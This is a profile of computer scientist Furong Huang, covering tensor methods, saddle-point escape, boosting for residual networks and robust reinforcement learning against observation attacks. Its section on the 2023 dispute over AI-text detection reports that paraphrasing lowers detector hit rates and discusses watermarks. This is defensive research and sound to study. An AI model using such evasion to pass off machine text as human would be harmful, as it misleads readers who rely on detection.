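# Furong Huang: from tensor methods at UC Irvine to trustworthy AI at Maryland

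## Education, posts, honours and current role

Furong Huang is a computer scientist and tenured associate professor at the University of Maryland. She works on AI agents, robots and trustworthy machine learning, the study of how to make learned systems reliable, robust, fair and predictable as well as accurate. She studied electrical engineering at Zhejiang University in China and completed her doctorate under Anima Anandkumar at the University of California, Irvine, in 2016. She then spent a year at Microsoft Research in New York before joining Maryland in 2017.

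In this field, robustness is how well a system keeps working when chance or an attacker disturbs its inputs. *Huang Receives NSF and J.P. Morgan Research Awards* (2019), a notice by the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS), gives two examples of failure: a home security system that mistakes a stranger in pixelated sunglasses for the homeowner, and a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for an advertisement on a rainy day. Huang also studies how systems make a sequence of decisions. This is usually done with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. More recently she has taken up alignment, which means making an AI system act as people intend and in keeping with their values. In *Furong Huang Builds AI Systems Designed to Act Reliably*, an interview with her department at the University of Maryland,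 she describes alignment as a goal for both software agents and robots, and adds that people should be able to anticipate what such systems will do.

Her title has not changed since 2024. *Furong Huang*, her profile at the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds, still listed her as an associate professor in August 2026. Four of her computer science colleagues became full professors that summer, but the University of Maryland's *45 Faculty Members Promoted* (2026) does not list her among the new professors.

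She holds her post jointly in the Department of Computer Science and in UMIACS. Her department's profile, the University of Maryland's *Furong Huang*, also lists affiliations with the Center for Machine Learning, the Maryland Robotics Center, the programme in applied mathematics, statistics and scientific computation, and the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering, the field of her doctorate. TRAILS lists her as core faculty. She recently opened a laboratory with physical robots.

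### From wireless engineering to machine learning

Huang's doctoral thesis, *Discovery of Latent Factors in High-dimensional Data Using Tensor Methods* (2016), lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou. She moved from China to Irvine in 2010, on a university fellowship, to work on wireless communication. One of her subjects was cognitive radio, in which equipment looks for idle stretches of the radio spectrum and switches to them. Also in 2010, she and two co-authors published a conference paper on combining such stretches when the hardware limits what a radio can use.

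Huang told the University of Maryland that her advisor suggested a machine learning course in her first year, when she "had never heard of machine learning". She took the course at Irvine and says it changed her direction. She describes this as one of several pivots, as she later moved from unsupervised learning (finding structure in unlabelled data) to reinforcement learning and then to robotics. She advises students to build strong foundations and to be ready to rethink an approach when someone else publishes the idea first.

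Huang gave that account well over a decade after the event, but her thesis supports it. In the acknowledgements she thanks two Irvine professors, Max Welling and Alexander Ihler, for introducing her to machine learning. She does not say who taught the course, though it may well have been one of them. Her publications suggest a more gradual move than the story of a single course implies, with her engineering and statistical work evidently overlapping for a few years. In 2012 she was already publishing with Anandkumar, Daniel Hsu and Sham Kakade at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now known as NeurIPS. In 2013 she and Anandkumar still had a paper on spreading load across a system at a networking conference.

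Anandkumar was then an assistant professor, and Huang writes that it was "an honor to be her first Ph.D. student". She credits Anandkumar with building her confidence and guiding her early research, and calls her a role model as a successful woman in the field. The group had grown by 2016, and Huang thanks seven other members by name. An NSF grant for research on big data paid for part of her work.

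Huang spent most of 2014 on two internships at Microsoft Research, from March to May in Redmond, Washington, and from June to December at the New England laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Her mentors in Cambridge were Jennifer Chayes and Christian Borgs, and she writes that their support gave her the strength to pursue an academic career. Both were also among her co-authors on a 2015 workshop paper about identifying types of brain cell from images.

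The thesis is about latent-variable models, statistical models that explain observed data by hidden causes, such as the topics behind the words of a document. Huang recovers these causes by tensor decomposition, which splits a many-dimensional array of numbers into a sum of simple parts. Besides the proofs, she released four software packages for ordinary processors, graphics processors and computer clusters. The software helped her win a first prize while she was still a student.

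### New York and Maryland

After her doctorate, Huang spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, according to her ICLR conference biography, *Furong Huang*. She worked there with John Langford and Robert Schapire. In 2018, the three of them and Jordan Ash published a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning on training deep networks one block at a time, according to ML Anthology's bibliography *Langford, John*.

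Huang joined Maryland as a tenure-track assistant professor on July 1, 2017. UMIACS (2017) announced her arrival along with that of four other researchers, and described her subject as machine learning, high-dimensional statistics and distributed algorithms, applied to latent-variable models. This continued her thesis research, which she pursued for at least her first term. In November 2017 she gave a seminar for Virginia Tech, *Discovering Latent Factors in High-dimensional Data via Spectral Methods* (Virginia Tech, 2017), whose title was nearly the same as her dissertation's. Huang has said she chose Maryland for the department's strength in computer vision, language processing and robotics, and for how readily its researchers work together. She gave these reasons after she had begun working on robots herself, so hindsight may have influenced her answer.

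Seven years later the university gave her tenure. The University of Maryland's *UMD Announces Promotions for Computer Science Faculty Members* dates the promotion to the summer of 2024, and Huang gives the date as July 1. By then she described her research as focused on the "robustness, efficiency and fairness" of machine-learning models. She planned to study generative AI, develop ways to detect AI-generated content, and build models for teams of robots and people.

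### Prizes and research funding

Huang's department lists prizes and grants together and labels them all "award". The table separates them because prizes recognise existing work, while grants fund proposed work. It follows the University of Maryland's list, with additions from the awarding bodies and university notices.

| Year | Body and award | Kind | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | MLconf, Industry Impact Student Research Award | Prize | Doctoral research on tensor methods |
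| 2021 | NeurIPS workshop on safe and robust control of uncertain systems, best paper | Prize | A workshop paper |
| 2022 | NeurIPS workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, outstanding paper | Prize | A workshop paper |
| 2022 | MIT Technology Review, Innovators Under 35 Asia Pacific | Prize | Work on optimisation and on decision-making in new settings |
| 2024 | NeurIPS workshop on new frontiers in adversarial machine learning, best paper | Prize | *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation and Hide Training Data?* |
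| 2017 | Adobe, faculty research award | Funding | No project listed |
| 2019 | NSF, Research Initiation Initiative (CRII) | Funding | Guarantees for neural networks |
| 2019 | J.P. Morgan, faculty research award | Funding | Communities and trading behaviour in financial data |
| 2020 | J.P. Morgan, faculty research award | Funding | Security, privacy and fairness of financial models |
| 2022 | J.P. Morgan, faculty research award | Funding | No project listed |
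| 2023 | Microsoft, Accelerate Foundation Models Research | Funding | Sequential decision-making |
| 2024 | National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | Computing time | Detecting AI-made content, protecting intellectual property, reliable models |

The NSF grant best marks a change in the subject of her research. It was worth about $175,000 over two years, and the NSF reserves such grants for researchers in the first two years of a tenure-track post. UMIACS describes the aim as algorithms for compressed neural networks, with guarantees that training finds an optimal solution, that the network copes with unseen cases, and that it withstands an attacker who knows exactly how the algorithm works. These aims are very ambitious for a grant of that size. The proposal still drew on the non-convex optimisation and latent-variable models of her doctorate, but its subject was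 neural networks and the ways they can fail.

Huang's first award from J.P. Morgan came in the same year and brought $150,000. It was one of 47 that the bank made to university faculty and doctoral students in the first round of its AI research programme. Huang worked with Louiqa Raschid and Alberto Rossi of Maryland's business school on a plan to combine streams of financial data to identify communities of people and how they trade. In 2020 the bank funded a project closer to her later work. The University of Maryland's *Thomas Goldstein and Furong Huang Receive 2020 JPMorgan Faculty Research Award* lists three goals: to study how attacks on financial models affect markets, to stop leaks of customers' private data, and to keep protected attributes from skewing decisions, such as loan approvals, an example Huang gave.

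Tom Goldstein, a Maryland computer scientist who works on security threats to AI systems, has remained Huang's most regular fundraising partner. They lead a household robotics project for which the chip maker NVIDIA provides hardware. They are also the Maryland team on a $2.8 million robotics award from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which is shared among several institutions, according to the University of Maryland's *CS Faculty Part of $2.8M DARPA Award to Advance Autonomous Robotics*.

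The NAIRR pilot, a joint effort of the NSF and the Department of Energy, awarded Huang's team 20,000 hours on the graphics processors of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Hers was one of 35 projects it selected nationwide, according to the University of Maryland's *Furong Huang Part of New Federal Initiative to Advance AI*. Huang said the grant would let her group move from small prototypes to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

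In 2015, Huang won a Google-sponsored student award from MLconf, a machine-learning conference with a strong industrial following. The judges picked two winners, Huang and Virginia Smith of Berkeley, for work they thought could "disrupt the industry in the future". MLconf (2015) praised both Huang's mathematics and her effort to make her methods run on platforms that companies already used. She presented the work at the New York meeting in April 2016 (MLconf, 2016).

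The three best-paper awards come from workshops, smaller meetings that run alongside the NeurIPS conference and choose their own papers, so each winner was picked from one workshop's entries and not from the thousands of papers at NeurIPS. Maryland lists the workshops but not the papers' titles. The 2024 winning paper is about whether hidden marks in a language model's output can keep the model from reproducing copyrighted text. Michael-Andrei Panaitescu-Liess is its first author and Huang is the last of nine, the place that usually goes to the head of the group, so the prize belongs at least as much to her students and collaborators as to her. Huang was also a finalist for AI researcher of the year in the Women in AI Awards North America.

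Official records of this sort are good evidence for dates, posts, sums of money and a committee's good opinion of her, but much weaker evidence for the worth of the research, because university press offices write many of them and the citations simplify. For the 2022 honour, for example, MIT Technology Review's *Furong HUANG* credits her and her collaborators with the first proof that gradient information "guarantees convergence to optimal solutions" in non-convex optimisation. The university's own account, TRAILS's *Huang Named to Prestigious List of 35 Innovators Under 35*, has almost the same sentence but with "locally optimal". A non-convex problem is like a landscape with many valleys, in which a method that only steps downhill may stop at the bottom of a shallow one. That point would be locally optimal, whereas an optimal solution, without qualification, would be the lowest point anywhere.

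The university's wording is correct. In the thesis, Huang claims that gradient descent with random noise in its steps converges to a local minimum when the function being minimized meets a particular condition on its shape. The difference matters less than it sounds for tensor decomposition, where all the local minima can be equally good, as MLconf pointed out in 2015.

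## Proofs and data tests, from tensor methods to boosting

Huang's doctoral method builds on the method of moments, which Karl Pearson proposed in 1894. It fits a model by finding the parameters that would produce the averages seen in the data. The more common approach to latent-variable models is to search for the parameters that make the data most likely. In her thesis, Huang objects that this search is non-convex and can stop at a poor local optimum, and that the main alternative, random sampling, is typically slow. Matching moments can also lead to equations that nobody can solve efficiently. For many latent-variable models, however, averages over pairs, triples or quadruples of observations are enough to identify the model, and a tensor decomposition can then recover its parameters.

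### Finding topics by counting words

Huang (2018), in *Guaranteed Learning of Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods*, explains the method using a simple case in which every document has exactly one topic. Each topic h accounts for a share wₕ of the documents and has its own list of word probabilities, aₕ. In a sports topic, for instance, "team" and "score" might have high probabilities. The method estimates the shares and the lists from the words alone, in four steps.

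1. **Count.** Record how often each pair of words occurs together in a document, and do the same for each triple. With enough documents, the pair counts approach the matrix M₂ = Σ wₕ aₕ⊗aₕ and the triple counts approach the tensor M₃ = Σ wₕ aₕ⊗aₕ⊗aₕ. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next.
2. **Whiten.** Use the pairs to find a transformation W for which WᵀM₂W is the identity matrix. W shrinks each topic's list from one number per word in the vocabulary to one number per topic, and sets the topics at right angles to each other.
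3. **Decompose.** Apply W to the triples and split the resulting small tensor into simple parts, one per topic.
4. **Read off the topics.** Undo W on each part to recover that topic's word probabilities. The weight of the part gives the topic's share.

Whitening makes the problem small enough to solve. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10¹⁵ possible triples, but with 100 topics the whitened tensor has only a million entries. *Online Tensor Methods for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Huang, Niranjan and colleagues, 2013) avoids building even this smaller tensor. It uses stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small downhill steps, each computed from a random sample of the data. Each step moves the estimated parts towards the observed triples and away from one another. Anandkumar and others had already shown that the tensor approach was correct, and this paper's main contribution was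 to make it fast.

The method requires the topics to be linearly independent, meaning that no topic's word list is a weighted combination of the others. The counts also contain some error because they come from a finite sample. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so a hundred times as many documents cuts it by a factor of ten.

Pairs alone cannot identify the topics, because whitening turns the pair matrix into the identity matrix I, which looks the same from every direction. With two topics, a unit vector x at any angle θ gives xᵀIx = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The matrix can therefore be written as the sum of parts along the axes e₁ and e₂, or along any other two perpendicular directions, so it cannot show which directions are the real topics.

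For the fourth-order tensor e₁⊗⁴ + e₂⊗⁴, the same calculation gives cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ, which is 1 along e₁ or e₂ but only 1/2 at 45 degrees, so the true directions stand out as peaks. Triples work similarly, with a value of about 0.71 at 45 degrees. This is why Huang's tutorial concludes that three words is the minimum document length for identifying the topics.

### Speed and accuracy on a Facebook network

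The same algebra can find communities in a social network. People take the place of documents and their friends take the place of words, so a triple is one person's links to three friends. Huang and colleagues tested this on a Facebook network from a US university, with 18,163 people and 766,800 friendships. They took the true communities from profile details such as high school and dormitory, which they withheld from the algorithm. They compared the method with variational inference, which maximises an approximation to the likelihood.

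| Method | Communities sought | Threshold | Seconds | Error | True communities recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, graphics processor | 500 | 0.015 | 468 | 0.018 | 100% |
| Tensor, graphics processor | 500 | 0.020 | 468 | 0.014 | 71% |
| Variational | 500 | None listed | 86,808 | 0.031 | 100% |
| Tensor, graphics processor | 100 | 0.070 | 190 | 0.019 | 100% |
| Tensor, ordinary processor | 100 | 0.05 | 309 | 0.118 | 95% |
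| Tensor, ordinary processor | 100 | 0.08 | 309 | 0.024 | 62% |
| Variational | 100 | None listed | 10,795 | 0.070 | 100% |

With 500 communities, the tensor method took about eight minutes and variational inference took a day, a 185-fold difference. Some of this probably comes from the hardware, since the paper describes a single machine with two eight-core CPUs and a graphics card, and the variational code most likely ran on the CPUs. The CPU version of the tensor method gives a fairer comparison. With 100 communities, it was still 35 times faster than variational inference, but it either made larger errors or missed more than a third of the communities.

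The threshold removes weak memberships from the tensor method's output, and a small change to it can matter a lot. On a network of Yelp reviews, lowering the threshold from 0.020 to 0.015 raised recovery from 72% to 100% but raised the error from 0.064 to 0.336. Calculating either figure requires knowing the true communities, which someone using the method on new data would not know.

The authors also devised the error score. It matches each estimated community with every true community it significantly correlates with, adds up the average membership errors of these matches, and divides by the number of true communities. They argue that the usual score, normalised mutual information, is too lenient because it counts only the closest match. Spurious matches raise the error in their score, but a true community with no match adds nothing, which helps explain why the error on Facebook fell when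 recovery dropped to 71%. The score may also favour output that a threshold has already cleaned. On part of DBLP, a database of computer science publications, variational inference scored 16.38. No match can add more than 1, so each true community must have had more than 16 matches on average. That could mean variational inference did badly, or just that its output needed the same cleaning.

The speed advantage is therefore convincing and the accuracy advantage less so. Huang's thesis has better evidence on accuracy from a test on 8 million PubMed documents, where the tensor method reached a higher likelihood than variational inference and was at least ten times faster. Likelihood is a standard measure that variational inference tries to raise and the tensor method never computes. A test on 300,000 New York Times articles took about two minutes but gives much weaker evidence on accuracy,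 because the authors judged the topics by eye, and the first topic begins with the words "prompting", "complicated" and "eviscerated".

### Escaping from saddle points

The 2013 paper proves that the moments and the whitening are correct, but not that the gradient steps end at the right parts. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015), by Rong Ge, Huang, Chi Jin and Yang Yuan, proves that they do for a new version of the problem. The authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed most.

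Gradient descent stops wherever the slope is zero. That may be the bottom of a valley or a saddle point, like the top of a mountain pass, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. Tensor decomposition has many valleys and saddle points because the order and signs of the parts don't affect the answer. For example, a fourth-order tensor with ten parts has about 3.7 billion equally correct solutions (10! orderings times 2¹⁰ choices of sign).

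The authors' answer was to identify a class of functions whose saddles are easy to leave. A function is *strict saddle* if it curves upwards in every direction at each local minimum, and curves downwards in at least one direction at every other point of zero slope. In mathematical terms, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has only positive eigenvalues at the minima and at least one negative eigenvalue at the other points. The function x³ fails the test, because at zero it has neither slope nor curvature. The proof uses a stronger version with margins, in which every point must meet at least one of three conditions:

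- the slope is at least ε;
- the curvature in some direction is −γ or lower;
- the point is within a distance δ of a local minimum, and the function is bowl-shaped around that minimum.

The function x² − y², which has a saddle at (0, 0), shows why noise helps. Plain gradient descent from (1, 0) moves along the x-axis towards the saddle and gets stuck there, because the slope in the y direction is zero all the way. If y is nudged to 0.001, each step with a step size of 0.1 multiplies y by 1.2, so after 38 steps it has passed 1, well away from the saddle. The algorithm of Ge and colleagues adds a random nudge of this kind to every step. The nudges point in all directions, so some of them push downhill, and the gradient steps then move the algorithm further from the saddle.

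Their main theorem covers strict saddle functions that are bounded and smooth. With a small enough step size η, the noisy algorithm very probably comes within about √η of a local minimum after about 1/η² steps. These estimates omit logarithms and factors that grow polynomially with the other quantities, including the number of dimensions. Halving the distance therefore takes about 16 times as many steps.

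The proof takes the three conditions in turn. Where the slope is large, a step lowers the function on average. Near a saddle, the noise lowers it within a limited number of steps. Near a local minimum, the algorithm almost always stays close. A bounded function cannot fall forever, so the algorithm must eventually reach a minimum.

To apply the theorem to tensors, the authors designed a function that measures the overlap between the estimated parts. They proved that it has the strict saddle property and that every local minimum is a correct decomposition. In simulations with ten dimensions, minimising this function always converged within 10,000 steps, while the more obvious approach of minimising the reconstruction error sometimes did not.

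Later work greatly strengthened the result. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, point out that the 2015 method needs at least on the order of d⁴ steps in d dimensions, or 10²⁴ steps for a model with a million parameters. They add noise only when the slope is small, and their bound grows with the fourth power of the logarithm of d, which is about 36,000 for the same model before constants and other factors. Ge and Jin had also worked on the 2015 paper, but Huang was not involved in the 2017 one. The 2017 bound applies when each step uses the exact gradient. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, extended the analysis to gradients from random samples. In that setting, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of d under an extra smoothness condition and in proportion to d without it.

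Even without added noise, gradient descent from a random starting point almost always avoids strict saddles eventually. But Du, Lee and colleagues showed in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) that this can take exponentially long even on fairly natural functions, so the noise does matter. The strict saddle condition is also restrictive. According to the textbook *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), some arrangements of saddle points are intractable to escape. Researchers still use the condition, for example in *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) and *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025).

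This theorem guarantees a local minimum for strict saddle functions, a far weaker result than the unqualified "optimal solutions" in MIT Technology Review's citation. Finding the best solution to an arbitrary non-convex problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can exist unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. The magazine also credits the work with laying the theoretical foundations for optimisation in deep learning. This is generous, as Ge and colleagues cite neural networks as a motivation but prove the strict saddle property only for tensor problems. The claim that the work was first is better supported. *Escaping Saddle Points Efficiently with Occupation-Time-Adapted Perturbations* (2020), for instance, credits the 2015 paper with the "first step" in showing that noise lets gradient descent escape saddles in polynomial time.

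### Training a network one block at a time

In postdoctoral work with Langford and Schapire, Huang took a different approach to non-convexity, training the network in parts rather than all at once. *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory* (Huang, Ash and colleagues, 2018) studies residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum. Engineers usually train all the blocks together by end-to-end backpropagation, which sends the error signal back through the entire network. The paper's algorithm, BoostResNet, trains one block at a time from the bottom up.

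BoostResNet borrows from boosting, a technique Schapire helped invent that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. It puts a temporary linear classifier on top of the first block and trains the two together. The block's output then becomes the input to the second block, which is trained with its own temporary classifier, and the process repeats for each later block. Examples that the network still misclassifies count for more in later rounds. Boosting normally adds up the classifiers' votes, but a residual network adds up features, so BoostResNet defines each weak classifier as the difference between two successive temporary ones, after scaling. When these differences are added, the intermediate terms cancel and only the last classifier remains, so the others can be discarded, leaving an ordinary residual network.

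The guarantee depends on a weak-learning condition. Let c be the correlation between a temporary classifier's output and the correct labels, averaged over the weighted examples. Each new block must close at least a fraction γ² of the gap between c² and 1. If c is 0.6 and γ is 0.1, the next block only has to raise c to about 0.605. The condition also restricts the covariance between successive classifiers to prevent them from working against each other.

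If every block meets the condition, the training error after T blocks is at most exp(−Tγ²/2). The error bound falls exponentially with depth, but for realistic values it can be very loose:

| γ | 25 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 1.1% | Below 0.001% |

The paper's image networks had 25 blocks. With γ at 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 88% on a two-way choice, where guessing gives 50%. On one of the image tasks, the measured γ stayed above zero, so the condition held, but a positive γ alone does not make the bound useful. The bound also covers only the training examples, and a separate bound for new examples becomes weaker as the network gets deeper.

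The experiments covered two kinds of residual network. The first used fully connected blocks to recognise handwritten digits. End-to-end training got worse as the network grew deeper, while BoostResNet continued to do well. The second used convolutional blocks, the more common design for images, to classify house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and small pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). In the longer runs, BoostResNet's training finished with end-to-end backpropagation.

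| Test images | Gradient updates | Accuracy with BoostResNet | Accuracy with end-to-end training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 300 million | 93.8% | 83% |
| SVHN | 20 billion | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 billion | 82.1% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 billion | 88.1% | 90.0% |

On convolutional networks, BoostResNet was a fast way to start training but not a replacement for the usual method. It needs much less memory because it works on one block at a time. On SVHN its early lead disappeared with longer training, and on CIFAR-10 it finished 1.9 points behind. Huang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to a poor network design that overfits the data. Both versions fit the training images almost perfectly, but they had the same design, so the design does not explain why the version that began with BoostResNet did worse.

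## Experiments on robustness, fairness and AI-generated content

Judging by her papers and grants, Huang moved to trustworthy machine learning between 2019 and 2022. Her 2018 paper on BoostResNet was about how to train a network, and her 2019 NSF proposal added the question of how a network could withstand an attacker. In 2021 she shared a workshop prize for work on safe and robust control. By October 2022 her group had published a paper entirely about defending agents from attack, partly funded by a DARPA programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. AI-generated text and images became a second subject in 2023.

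### Training agents for the worst case

In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who changes what an agent observes but not the world itself. For example, the attacker might add faint noise to a self-driving car's camera images while the road stays the same. At every step, the attacker can alter the observation by up to a fixed amount, ε. Yongyuan Liang, then at the Shanghai AI Lab, and Yanchao Sun of Maryland contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Ruijie Zheng and Huang.

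One earlier defence trains the policy to choose similar actions when observations are similar. This can fail if a small mistake is very costly. The paper illustrates the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are fine without an attacker, but on the second a slight deviation is fatal. Another defence trains an attacker alongside the agent, which works better but roughly doubles the cost of training. Liang and colleagues' method, WocaR-RL, estimates the damage an attacker could do without training one:

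1. **Find the possible mistakes.** Calculate bounds on the policy network's output for all observations within the budget. These give a set of actions that includes every action the attacker could provoke.
2. **Estimate the worst case.** Train a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward if the attacker provokes the worst of these actions at every future step.
3. **Improve the policy.** Favour actions that score well both in normal conditions and in the critic's worst case.
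4. **Steady the policy.** Penalise it for changing its action when the observation changes slightly, especially in states where the choice of action matters most. In the video game Pong, this means when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

The critic learns from the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ min Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount on future rewards. The minimum covers the actions a′ that the attacker could provoke in s′, and the equation averages over possible next states. Suppose an action earns 1 now, γ is 0.9, and the episode ends after one more step. The agent's intended next action earns 10, but an attacker could trick it into one that earns 2. The action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 in normal conditions but only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 in the worst case.

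Repeatedly applying this equation provably gives the policy's true worst-case reward, provided the set of possible mistakes is exact. In practice, the set may include actions that the attacker could not provoke, so the estimate can be lower than the true worst-case reward. The critic is also a neural network and makes errors, so the proof doesn't guarantee how a trained agent will perform.

The experiments covered four simulated robots and four Atari games. For the robots, the method was added to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and compared with plain PPO and four earlier defences under five kinds of attack. For the attacks that use reinforcement learning, 100 attackers were trained and the lowest score reported. The table gives average rewards without an attack and under whichever attack did the most harm. PA-ATLA, which trains an attacker alongside the agent, was the best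 earlier defence by this measure on all four robots.

| Robot | Plain PPO: no attack / worst attack | PA-ATLA: no attack / worst attack | WocaR: no attack / worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Hopper | 3,167 / 160 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 804 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −2,580 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

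WocaR had the highest worst-case score on every robot. It beat PA-ATLA by 56% on Hopper but by only 6% on Ant, where the difference was smaller than the usual variation between episodes. The attacks still reduced WocaR agents' reward by 29% to 43%. WocaR's clearest advantage is that it needs less training. On Hopper it took 2.3 hours and 2 million steps, compared with 5.2 hours and 5 million steps for PA-ATLA.

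On the Atari game RoadRunner, WocaR's reported reward under the strongest attack was 539% higher than that of a defence called RADIAL. This comparison is rather flattering, because another defence, SA-DQN, also beat RADIAL on that game, and WocaR's lead over SA-DQN was 49%. WocaR's own score fell from 44,156 without an attack to 8,239 with one.

Both PA-ATLA and the attack that the authors call the strongest come from an earlier paper led by Sun, which means much of the comparison is between one group's own methods. The tests also cover only small changes made to observations after training. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a newer benchmark, lists other threats that researchers now study, such as tampering with an agent's rewards or environment. It credits "Huang et al." with the first systematic demonstration of attacks on reinforcement learning, but this refers to Sandy Huang, who published on the subject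 in 2017, not Furong Huang.

### Fairness in graduate admissions

In 2022 Huang became principal investigator of a three-year project on fairness in AI, with graduate admissions and degree completion as its test case. The NSF gave $625,000 and Amazon $375,000, according to TRAILS's *Researchers Work to Make Artificial Intelligence Genuinely Fair*. According to the University of Maryland, her co-investigators included Min Wu and Dana Dachman-Soled, and one aim was to help students from under-represented groups stay in science and engineering and complete their degrees.

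Huang planned to build "dynamic fairness classifiers", which would learn from changing data and make many decisions over a long period. This is close to her work on reinforcement learning because each decision, such as admitting a student, affects the data available for later ones. The announcement describes plans, not results, so it is better evidence of her interests than of progress on fairness.

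### The dispute over AI-written text

In spring 2023 two groups in Huang's department reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether anyone can reliably detect AI-written text. Soheil Feizi's group published its paper on March 17, and Huang's group replied on April 10.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Feizi's group, proved a limit that applies to every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine text. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. The limit is

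AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept this formula but apply it to n texts from the same source instead of one. The limit becomes

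AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TVₙ − TVₙ²/2, where TVₙ ≈ 1 − exp(−nI)

Here I is the Chernoff information, which measures how quickly evidence builds up with each text. Unless the two sources are identical, I is above zero, so TVₙ approaches 1 as n grows and the limit on detection disappears. If the distance for one text is δ, the authors calculate that an AUROC of ε takes

n ≥ (1/δ²) ln(2/(1 − ε))

Suppose the distance between human and machine text is 0.1 for a single sentence. The best possible AUROC is then 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. A detector that mislabels 1% of human-written sentences can correctly identify at most 11% of machine-written ones. By Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, reaching an AUROC of 0.95 takes 100 × ln 40, or about 369 sentences.

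That number is probably too low. The proof assumes that the best detector always reaches the upper limit on AUROC, but this is true only for some pairs of sources. The best detector is guaranteed to reach only 1/2 + TVₙ/2, and using this value gives about 600 sentences. The main conclusion, that more text makes detection possible, still holds.

The two theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Feizi's group assumes a fixed amount of text and expects better models to reduce the distance between human and machine writing. Huang's group assumes that some distance will remain, because human writers are so diverse, and that the detector can keep collecting independent samples from one source. An active social-media account might supply 600 sentences, but a student essay rarely would. If better models cut the distance from 0.1 to 0.01, the detector would need 100 times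 as much text, or about 60,000 sentences.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Sentences in an essay share a topic and an author, so each new one adds less evidence than an independent one would. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second theorem for dependent sentences, which requires more sentences.

Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the distance between human text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that it shrank as the model grew. Paraphrasing also cut the share of machine text that one OpenAI detector caught from 100% to 60%, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of human text. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the AUROC of OpenAI's detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered the scores by about 15%, but longer passages still raised them. When a simple classifier judged two texts from the same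 source instead of one, its score rose from 0.73 to 0.97.

Their estimate for an ideal detector is less convincing. It rises from 0.58 for a detector given single words to 0.97 for one given six-word sequences. But the estimate is based on only about 500 human and 500 machine passages from each dataset, and most six-word sequences would appear just once in a sample that small. Two sets of purely human passages would probably also look very different by this measure.

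Souradip Chakraborty, a doctoral student, was first author on Huang's paper. Two other students, Sicheng Zhu and Bang An, worked on it with Amrit Singh Bedi, a research scientist at the Maryland Robotics Center, and Dinesh Manocha, a Distinguished University Professor. Herd reports in *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools* that Goldstein's group was working on a third approach, a watermark that a language model hides in its choice of words. The watermark fits Huang's theory well because it widens the gap between human and machine text, which reduces the amount of text needed for detection.

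In the University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?*, Feizi called reliable detectors "very unlikely", while Huang expected "a constant arms race" between generators and detectors. She argued that detectors would improve if they had more examples to learn from. This is plausible, but her theorem concerns how much text a detector needs from the source it is judging, not how many examples it learns from. They agreed that the detectors of the time were imperfect and that an imperfect detector could still be useful.

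Huang, Chakraborty, Bedi and Manocha later helped write *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey that covers both results. It notes that a weak detector may be enough to reduce some kinds of misuse, but that stopping a determined disinformation campaign takes a strong one.

The way people use AI has since made the question harder. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) points out that machine text now mixes with human writing in all areas of life. Both theorems compare a purely human source with a purely machine one, so neither covers a paragraph that a person drafts and then asks a chatbot to improve.

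### Stress tests for image watermarks

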